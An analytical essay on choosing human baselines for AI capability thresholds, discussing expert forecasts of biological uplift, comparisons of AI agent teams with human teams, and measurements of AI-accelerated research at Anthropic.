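Most respondents expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected a model to match the team of virologists after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then measured the team's performance and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched it in April 2025. TIME ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely".

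The survey doesn't quite support that headline. A forecaster's overall estimate R has to be an average of two conditional estimates, one for a world where the model passes the test by the given date (C) and one for a world where it does not (N). If p is the probability of passing,

R = pC + (1 − p)N.

If a forecaster put the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given the test score at 1.5%, they can't have put the chance of a model getting that score above 20%, because the risk without it can't be negative. If they put that chance at 10%, the risk without the score would be about 0.17%. Group medians don't have to obey this rule, but a consistent forecaster's estimates do. The 1.5% therefore applied to a scenario the forecaster thought unlikely, in which AI had advanced much faster than expected. The forecaster may have imagined a model with many other abilities as well, whereas o3's result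 showed only that a model could get the test score. Someone who learned of that result could reasonably conclude that the danger was greater than they had thought, or that the test was easier than they had thought.

### What respondents could have meant by "top team"

The Forecasting Research Institute has published little about the five teams of virologists, and respondents made their forecasts before anyone had measured the teams' performance, so they had to imagine how well the best team would do. One respondent might have pictured a leading research group with weeks to consult its records, and another a few colleagues with only an afternoon.

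Some of the error about timing may therefore come from misjudging the human baseline, because virologists did worse on this test than many people would have guessed. The best team probably scored about 44%, since o3 matched it. A forecaster who predicted o3's score perfectly but expected the team to score 80% would still have given a date years too late, because even in mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about 54%.

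The survey also had a scenario about individuals, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular known virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that case at 1.25%, slightly less than the 1.5% for a model that matched the team's test score. This order is surprising because answering written questions as well as a team doesn't guarantee that anyone can do the laboratory work, whereas the scenario about non-experts assumes that a great many people can. Perhaps respondents thought that a model as good as a top team would also help skilled attackers, or took its score as a sign of rapid progress in general. The gap could also be due to chance, because each figure is the median of only 46 answers.

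The two scenarios differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of naming a team as the baseline. A cleaner survey would use the same test in three questions, with the typical expert, the top expert and the team as the respective baselines, and give respondents all three scores.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) worded a threshold entirely in terms of individuals. It assumes that, in a trial, a model enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a known virus, and that the model also helps with planning. Righetti estimated that this would raise the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

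| Imagined result | Who appears in it | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model matches the top team on the VCT | A team, as the baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Half of non-experts can make a known virus | Individuals who are helped | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Another 10% of graduates can do so, with help in planning (Righetti) | Individuals who are helped | 0.15% | 1.0% |

In all three results, the risk rises by a factor of between four and seven, although the capabilities are very different. Righetti's uncertainty is much wider, with 90% intervals of 0.02% to 1.4% before the threshold and 0.15% to 13% after it, so the two overlap. Righetti also used the institute's survey to estimate how many people could make such a virus without AI. After allowing for those who would give up, the median answers implied that about 1% of science and engineering graduates and 11% of people with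 doctorates in laboratory biology could do it. But individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and experts who disagree that much about what people can do without a model can't agree on how much a model adds.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial let the institute check such beliefs against a measured result. While the trial was running, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict what share of novices would finish all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

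| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17), median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (30), median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed, and all three expected models to help, but the trial found no clear benefit on its main outcome.

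Chance can't explain the whole error. Only four of the 77 people with models finished, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is above that range. The forecasts for people without models were better. Five of those 76 people finished, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the overall median forecast of 12% was not clearly wrong, although the virologists' 30% was far too high.

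The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but the virologists came closest on the size of the uplift. The virologists' median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate of about 1.4 for a typical task. This comparison is rough because the ratio of two medians isn't the same as the median of each person's ratio. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do with only the internet, which left less room for a model to help. The choice of forecasters should depend on whether a threshold is based on how many novices succeed or on how much a model helps them.

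The groups are also small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between them was statistically significant. The virologists' forecast for people with models came closest to significance (P = 0.065 against everyone else). Comparing superforecasters with all the domain experts gave P values of 0.24 for people with models and 0.73 for people without. The published forecasts are medians, but Parry and colleagues used t-tests, which compare averages, so a few extreme answers could hide a difference between typical members. They also redrew the samples at random many times, and the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the redraws, which makes that order more likely than not but leaves considerable doubt.

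Other evidence gives little reason to prefer superforecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks in a 2022 tournament and later checked 38 of the questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

The virologists may have overestimated novices because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's organisers were also too optimistic, even after consulting experts and running pilot tests. A company that asks virologists whether a novice could follow a model's advice may also get answers that overestimate novices.

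### How much the trial changed estimates of risk

Before they knew the results, the 77 forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted as large if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

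Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a small change, given that the results surprised most of them. It may also depend on who is counted, because a footnote by Parry and colleagues implies an initial median of 0.2% for all 77 forecasters, although their main text gives 0.3%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

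The forecasters also estimated the annual risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the people with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded compared with only 5% of those without models, and 1.3% if half of the people with models succeeded. Each additional ten percentage points of success therefore added, on average, a little over 0.2 percentage points of annual risk. Extending that trend to a success rate of zero leaves a risk of about 0.2%, presumably from accidents and from people who are already skilled.

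A repeat of the same size could detect a rise from 5% to 25%, which requires only 49 people in each group according to the calculation for the earlier trials. But after seeing the results, the forecasters gave a median forecast for people with access to models of only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to distinguish 7% from 5%.

The forecasts for 2026 were also close together, with the middle half between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, a rate in that range requires exactly five successes. Even if the true rate were 7%, a repeat of the trial would produce exactly five only about 18% of the time. The forecasters had seen the same trial and each other's answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

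### Two errors in opposite directions

| | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model matches the top team of virologists on a test | After 2030 | April 2025 | More than five years too late |
| Novices with models finish three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | About five times too high |

These errors don't cancel out. Expecting high test scores too late leads people to underestimate how soon a test-based threshold will be crossed, while expecting too much practical uplift leads them to overestimate what crossing it means. The surveys had different panels, so the same people did not necessarily make both mistakes. Together, though, the surveys suggest that experts thought test scores and practical ability were more closely connected than they were in 2025.

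The forecasts related to o3 show how large the resulting disagreement can be. The median expert in the 2025 survey put the risk for 2028 at 1.5% if a model matched the top team, which o3 did. After the Active Site trial, which included o3 among its models, the median forecaster put the risk for 2028 at 0.2%, less than a seventh of the survey figure.

Some of that gap may come from the different panels and slightly different definitions of an epidemic. The trial was also limited to novices working alone for eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst the most capable models could do. A model that does little for these novices could still help a skilled team. In that case, the test score might be a better warning about the team than the trial result, but neither survey measured this.

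TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the 2025 respondents again, to see whether they had raised their estimates as they had said they would. The institute doesn't appear to have published any results. The forecasts by Parry and colleagues are the nearest substitute. The institute collected the first of them after it announced that o3 matched the top team, yet the median was again about 0.3%. Either many of these forecasters didn't know about the result, or they found it less alarming than the earlier panel had expected to. If the second is right, a company shouldn't assume that experts will stand by a conditional forecast when the condition comes true.

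### Consequences for thresholds

Anyone who sets a threshold using a test score as a proxy for risk needs to estimate how often harmless models would pass. Suppose that 10% of new models would give substantial practical help to an attacker, and that 90% of those pass the test. If 10% of harmless models also pass, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If 60% of harmless models pass, because models have improved at written questions generally, that chance falls to 14%. A model that fails still has only about a 3% chance of being dangerous, so the test can help rule out danger even when a pass is weak evidence of it.

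That doesn't justify ignoring a high score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models outscored experts on several computer-based tests, so novices do gain much of the models' knowledge. A high score may even justify safeguards until a laboratory trial is finished. The company's framework should specify in advance which trial result would lead it to remove those safeguards. Otherwise, the company could pick whichever evidence suits it.

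Forecasts of when a model will pass a test are a poor basis for planning. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that trusted the 2025 panel would have expected at least five years to prepare. Starting to build them when a model reaches some fraction of the human score, such as half, would be safer than waiting for the predicted date.

Estimates of the risk itself are even harder to check. The chance of a year without an epidemic is almost the same whether the annual risk is 1.5% or 0.3% (98.5% and 99.7%). It would take about 190 such years to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Companies can only test experts on questions that are answered sooner, such as trial results and test scores, and give more weight to those who do well. They should ask for separate forecasts with and without the model, because the virologists' errors would have been much less obvious if they had given only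 the ratio of the two.

None of these forecasts concerned teams of attackers. The 2025 survey compared the model with a team on a test, and everyone in the trial worked alone. Nobody knows whether experts tend to overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to replace the specialist a well-resourced team lacks, which they must judge under Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. A company could begin to find out by asking experts to forecast the results of its own team exercises before it runs them.

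The 2025 panel also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make a virus, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. Respondents also had to assume that the most capable models would be proprietary. Since then, open-weight models have passed o3's score on the VCT. Developers' safeguards can't control what people do with those models, so the 0.4% is probably too low for capabilities that open-weight models already have.

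### Newer forecasts from people and models

Later surveys cover broader risks and don't repeat the questions about virologists or novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI remained a capable assistant and 1% if it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These scenarios compare AI with individuals and are far more general than a biology test, so the forecasts can't show which human baseline a weapons threshold should use.

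Experts' answers also depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) reported a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. A framework that quotes an expert estimate without the exact question could make the same danger look negligible or almost routine.

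In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models, which it updates weekly. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, estimate the risks of epidemics, cyberattacks and other disasters. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% from human experts who had answered a similar question. The models also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than they expect. The measure of progress is an index of benchmark scores, which has no human baseline.

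AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. A capability threshold depends on how much the risk would rise if a model reached a certain level, which is a conditional question. Forecasts of uplift trials are easier to check, and AI models could make them cheaply before each trial begins. Researchers could then compare the models' errors with those of virologists and superforecasters on the same trials.

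## What should a team of AI agents be compared with?

Companies now run AI models in teams, so a comparison with people has to specify whether each side is an individual or a team. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents spent 88 hours finding OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard and his team had begun the same job in 2024 and expected it to take years.

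The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. That is 28,700 agent-hours. If the first run had 50 agents working around the clock, it took about 13,000, less than half as many. But the first run produced about 6 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates), three times as many as the second.

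The second team also had a head start, because Anthropic gave it 47 proved lemmas from the first run and a list of 59 intermediate milestones. A human team would need the same material for a fair comparison.

### Many copies of one model

If 1,000 copies of a model attempt a task without communicating, they form a nominal group. They are less varied than 1,000 people, who have different educations and careers. The copies have identical training, so they share any gaps it left, and their answers differ only because of chance and any differences in their instructions.

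The effect of these shared gaps grows with the number of copies. The table applies the nominal-group formula to two invented models that each solve 2% of tasks in a single run. The first has a 2% chance of solving each task. The second has a 20% chance on one task in ten and no chance on the others.

| Separate runs per task | First model: at least one success | Second model: at least one success |
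|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 250 | 99% | 10% |

An evaluator can't tell these two models apart after one run each, but after 250 runs, one has solved nearly every task and the other has still solved only 10%. Evaluators therefore need to run each task many times to predict what a large number of agents could do.

The table counts a task as solved if any run succeeds, which is realistic only if someone can recognise the success. Mathematicians can do this easily with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Without such a check, a user might rely on a majority vote, which would pick the copies' most common answer even if it is wrong.

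Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. By the formula given earlier for correlated teammates, 10,000 agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. Using models from several developers should reduce the correlation, although models trained on much the same text may still share many mistakes.

### When more agents help, and when they hurt

Agents that share their work are an interacting team. They can work in parallel, and Anthropic notes that they can also specialise, with some solving the main problem while others do supporting tasks. In 2025, Anthropic tested a research system in which one Claude Opus 4 agent directed others running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It did best on questions that agents could investigate in several independent directions. These questions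 are similar to Steiner's additive tasks.

That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of more computing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of agent team on equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, which agents could divide up, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Messages between agents use part of a fixed budget, leaving less for the task. Teams also tended to help little or do harm once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

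Agent teams have process losses much like those of human teams. In the first Fermat project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. Excluding routine code, only about 7% of the finished proof came from those attempts, according to 量子位's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news article. The project recovered when the researcher moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of every statement still to be proved. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on.

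More ordinary problems can also limit a team. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because they used up the memory, disk space or processors. For the run with 1,000 agents, it gave each agent its own virtual machine and let them claim tasks and leave notes in a shared database.

The same model can fail or succeed depending on how people organise its copies. An evaluator who tests a poorly organised team may conclude that the model is below a human baseline, and a month later someone may publish a better way to coordinate agents. Better management improves human teams too, but Aum Shinrikyo could not have copied the management of a good laboratory the way an attacker can immediately copy a coordination program.

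### Matching the two sides

Evaluators also have to decide how many agents to run. Equal numbers are a natural choice when both sides are forecasting, as in the Metaculus comparison of ten people with ten bots, but they mean little when each agent costs a few dollars and can work without breaks. Three other rules are easier to defend, and each assumes a different kind of attacker.

| Rule | What the agents get | Attacker it assumes | Main weakness |
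|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost | As many runs as the human team's wages would buy | Someone with a fixed budget to spend on people or computing | The result changes whenever prices do |
| Equal time | As many runs as they can finish by the human team's deadline | Someone in a hurry with plenty of computing | Nothing limits the number of agents |
| Best achievable | Whatever raises their score, with the same freedom for the people | A state or rich organisation with time to experiment | Nobody knows when either side has reached its best |

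Suppose that five experts each work 150 hours over four weeks at $100 an hour, and solve half of a set of tasks. They cost $75,000. Each run of the first invented model takes six hours and costs $300, so the same money buys 250 runs, enough to solve 99% of the tasks if each task gets its own 250 runs. A lone attacker with $3,000 can afford only ten runs, which give an 18% chance of solving a given task. The model therefore outperforms the team when an attacker can spend $75,000 on a task, but does far worse than the team when the budget is $3,000.

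Comparing them over equal time gives a less definite answer. A single agent could finish 112 runs in the four weeks and would have a 90% chance of solving the task. A thousand agents could finish 112,000 runs, but those runs would cost $33.6 million. An equal-time rule therefore needs a spending limit, which again depends on the attacker's budget.

The second invented model solves at most 10% of the tasks at any budget, so the experts win under all three rules. The choice of rule matters most for models whose success depends on persistence and least for models with a gap in their knowledge.

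An equal-cost rule has the advantage that evaluators can take the budget from the threshold. Anthropic's assumed team for novel weapons has millions of dollars, and $3 million would buy 10,000 runs at $300 each. But if the price of a run halves, the same budget buys twice as many, and a model could cross a threshold without any change in its abilities. That is reasonable if the threshold is about danger, because the attacker benefits from the lower price too, but it means that a result can become outdated when prices fall.

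A developer's listed price may also be the wrong one to use. An attacker who runs thousands of agents through the developer's service risks attracting attention, which effectively limits the size of the team. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented machines avoids that limit but gets a weaker model.

The best-achievable rule is the most cautious and the hardest to apply. Jaffe and Sherburn came close to it on the human side of TasteVal by keeping the best of several experts' attempts, but they averaged the model's runs. To rule out danger from a state, evaluators would have to keep the best of the model's runs too, and try different ways of organising its copies.

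### When the baseline is a whole company

Matching budgets is even harder when the human side is an organisation. One route to Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares its models with its entire research staff, at up to about five times the cost. Nobody has run that comparison, and it would be hard to design. According to Zinner, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, says the model does not seem close to replacing the staff.

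Anthropic has focused on the other route, a doubling in the rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of it. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

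METR's main public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

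The threshold is an acceleration by a factor of two, which is in the middle of this range of uncertainty. In August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

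On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". The Mythos 5.2 system card, dated one day earlier, had said that that model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects but hasn't observed. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

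### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and separate copies of Claude rated it on a six-level scale of automation. No category was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

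Claude therefore both did the work and judged it, and copies of one model may share a tendency to overrate what AI contributes. The figure also measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the percentages refer to working time, and AI did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and AI do together.

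In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how large that gain must be if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. The argument has three steps, illustrated here with the example in Anthropic's policy, where doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one.

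1. If computing still only triples, as in a normal year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3).
2. Researchers need computing to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In a simple model, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to labour^0.5 × computing^0.5. To triple the rate without extra computing for experiments, the company needs nine times the labour.
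3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase grows over time.

Cotra uses a range of assumptions to estimate a speed-up of roughly ten times for researchers, with great uncertainty. Anthropic employees have informally reported about twelve times. Such reports deserve caution because METR (2026) found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find these effects hard to judge. The automation figures are another reason for doubt, since if a tenth of the work went no faster than before, researchers could be at most ten times as fast, even if the rest took no time.

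This estimate also shows why a company is a strange baseline for a team of agents. Ten people don't get ten times as much done as one, because they have to coordinate. Cotra compares the effect of AI to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people. If that's right, no human team is equivalent to the current combination of staff and models.

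Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the gain comes from AI. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. In the simple model above, if computing for experiments also tripled, the company would need only three times the labour instead of nine, and the extra computing would account for half of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's own version of the model, AI's share is below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, which is a different quantity. The objection may not change whether Anthropic has met its threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. AI could also fairly be credited with some of the extra computing if the company bought it because AI had made its researchers faster.

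### Measuring the pace instead of holding a contest

A contest between agents and a company's staff would take too long to be useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours of skilled human work. At that rate, the length would roughly triple during a six-month contest, so the result would describe an obsolete model. The contest would also take the staff away from their jobs.

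Control conditions without AI are also becoming harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers declined to take part because they might have to work without AI. Many also now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to record how long a task takes. A company can avoid both problems by comparing its present rate of progress with its past rate.

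The rate of progress also reflects effects that a contest would miss, including the work that people and agents do together, the time they lose coordinating, and bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power. Nobody has to choose a matching rule, because the company spends whatever it thinks worthwhile. The rate is also closely related to the danger the threshold is meant to address, that AI capabilities might advance too quickly for safeguards to keep up.

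But the rate of progress alone doesn't show what is causing it. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models' scores have improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can therefore double the rate of progress even if people do all the research. The past rate is also an uncertain baseline, since Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges.

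The evidence also arrives late. A benchmark score reflects research from months earlier, and Anthropic has admitted in its filings that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Relying on expectations avoids the delay but means using a forecast instead of a measurement.

Outsiders also depend on the company for data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders could more easily repeat a contest that used published tasks.

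The rate describes a company and its models together, so it can stay constant while AI takes over work that people used to do. It also can't predict what would happen if somebody stole a model, since the thief would get the agents without the researchers who direct them or the computing power they use. To estimate that danger, evaluators would still have to test what the agents can do without Anthropic's staff, on a budget the thief could afford.

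## Should a threshold name the typical expert, the top expert or the team?

No single human baseline suits every threat, because a low baseline, such as the typical expert, can lead a company to restrict a model that is still harmless, while a high one, such as an expert team, can leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

Few people have studied this choice directly. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (an average of 1.56), different thresholds for different capabilities (1.06) and several tiers of capability threshold (0.90). They agreed more strongly with basing capability thresholds on threat models, which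 describe how a harm could come about (1.05), than with basing them on uplift studies (0.61). But the survey didn't cover which people a model should be compared with.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Safeguards that come too early burden people who pose no danger. Filters block legitimate questions from biologists, security measures slow a company's own researchers, and competitors without such measures gain ground. False alarms may also make people take the next warning less seriously. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that these abilities did not require the stronger safeguards.

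Safeguards that come too late can allow irreversible harm. A company can remove an unnecessary filter in a day, but nobody can recall a stolen or published model. It can also be hard to tell when safeguards are late. In July 2026, for example, it was unclear whether Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold.

Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation. One participant said that a training compute threshold set too low brings too many models under scrutiny, and that one set too high becomes "a decorative measure".

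The hypothetical 100-question test from the start shows how changing the human baseline reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose the score at which a model becomes dangerous is unknown, but is equally likely to be any score from 30 to 90.

| Baseline | Score | Chance that safeguards come too late | Chance that they come too early | Best choice if a point of lateness costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
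| Typical expert | 40 | 17% | 83% | Five times as much as a point of earliness |
| Top expert | 60 | 50% | 50% | The same |
| Interacting team | 70 | 67% | 33% | Half as much |

The last column comes from a simple balance. Let F be the chance that the danger starts below the baseline. Raising the baseline by one point makes the safeguards a point later in the cases where the model is already dangerous, and saves a point of unnecessary restriction in the others. The best baseline is the one at which these effects are equal:

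F × cost of lateness = (1 − F) × cost of earliness.

For a threat that could kill millions of people, acting too late is probably far more than five times worse than acting too early, which favours a baseline at or below the typical expert. A team baseline makes sense if the safeguards are extremely expensive, or if the danger is unlikely to start until a model can do a whole team's work. Whether the danger starts that late depends on the threat. If only models that score above 60 could be dangerous, a baseline of 40 would be too early in every case.

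### The typical expert

A typical-expert baseline has practical advantages. A company can recruit dozens of qualified people, report their median with a margin of error, and let outsiders repeat the test with a different group. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews criticism that companies define their thresholds so loosely that observers could reasonably disagree about whether a model has met one. It also cites British government guidance that observers with the same information should reach the same conclusion. The median of a specified group on a fixed test comes close to that standard.

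A threshold set at the typical expert also gives an early warning. If the Frontier Model Forum is right that novices who stay well below expert level lack the skill to do serious harm, a company that acts when a model matches the typical expert will rarely act too late to address threats from novices.

But models may pass this baseline long before they add much danger. A model from February 2024 beat the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet in 2025 the Active Site trial found no clear benefit from much stronger models in its main outcome. A company that had introduced its strictest safeguards in early 2024 would have restricted many biologists with little evidence that it was stopping anyone dangerous. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer helps a company decide which models need more protection.

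Some critics therefore want much harder tests. They would design the test around a result that most people would accept as proof of danger, such as untrained people completing an entire harmless laboratory project with a model's help. This guards against a common pattern in which a model passes a test, people decide that the test was too easy, and the company commissions another. The objection is that such proof takes a long time to collect. A company that waits for it before acting has chosen a late threshold, even if the participants in the trial are novices.

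### The top expert

A top-expert baseline suits threats that only a few specialists could make possible. If 50 groups had everything they needed to develop a novel weapon except a leading specialist, and each had a 2% chance of recruiting one, on average one group would succeed. A model that could replace the specialist would remove the obstacle for all 50. A model that only matched a typical expert would add much less, because such groups can already hire people with recent doctorates. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons follows this reasoning.

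This baseline is hard to measure. If a narrow field has 30 leading specialists and a fifth of them agree to take a test, evaluators have six results. If their scores vary as much as those in the hypothetical test, with a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average extends about 14 points in each direction. For an average of 60, the interval would run from 46 to 74, which includes the team's 70. Evaluators also have to decide who the leading specialists are, and a famous scientist may not be the best at the task.

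A test with clear answers may miss what makes top experts valuable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that METR used to test models' judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore outscore every specialist on a set of questions and still choose research directions badly. Anthropic gave similar weaknesses as its reason for placing Claude Mythos Preview below the threshold for novel weapons.

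The threshold also covers the whole path from design to deployment, which makes a "not crossed" verdict easier to reach than a "crossed" one. Nobody can ethically test the whole path, so evaluators have to assess its parts. They need good evidence about every part to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but doubt about one part is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Suppose a model can do all ten parts of a project, and honest, careful evaluators have an independent 90% chance of recognising this for each part. They would recognise all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so they would miss the danger in about two cases out of three.

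Mowshowitz's objection also applies here, since a model could remove many smaller barriers without ever matching a top expert.

### The team

A team baseline is the most realistic for long projects that need several kinds of skill. In the five-step project described earlier, a model that matched each specialist in a separate test might still fail to carry results from one step to the next or to detect that an early mistake had spoiled later steps. Testing it against a team on the whole project would reveal such failures. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use team baselines for automated research, because a company's pace depends on what all its researchers achieve together.

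Testing teams is expensive, and the results are hard to check. The closest attempt to assess a whole research staff is METR's study of Anthropic. It would have been hard to check even without the redactions because, according to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders also can't repeat an assessment of Anthropic's research staff, as they could a test of 20 virologists.

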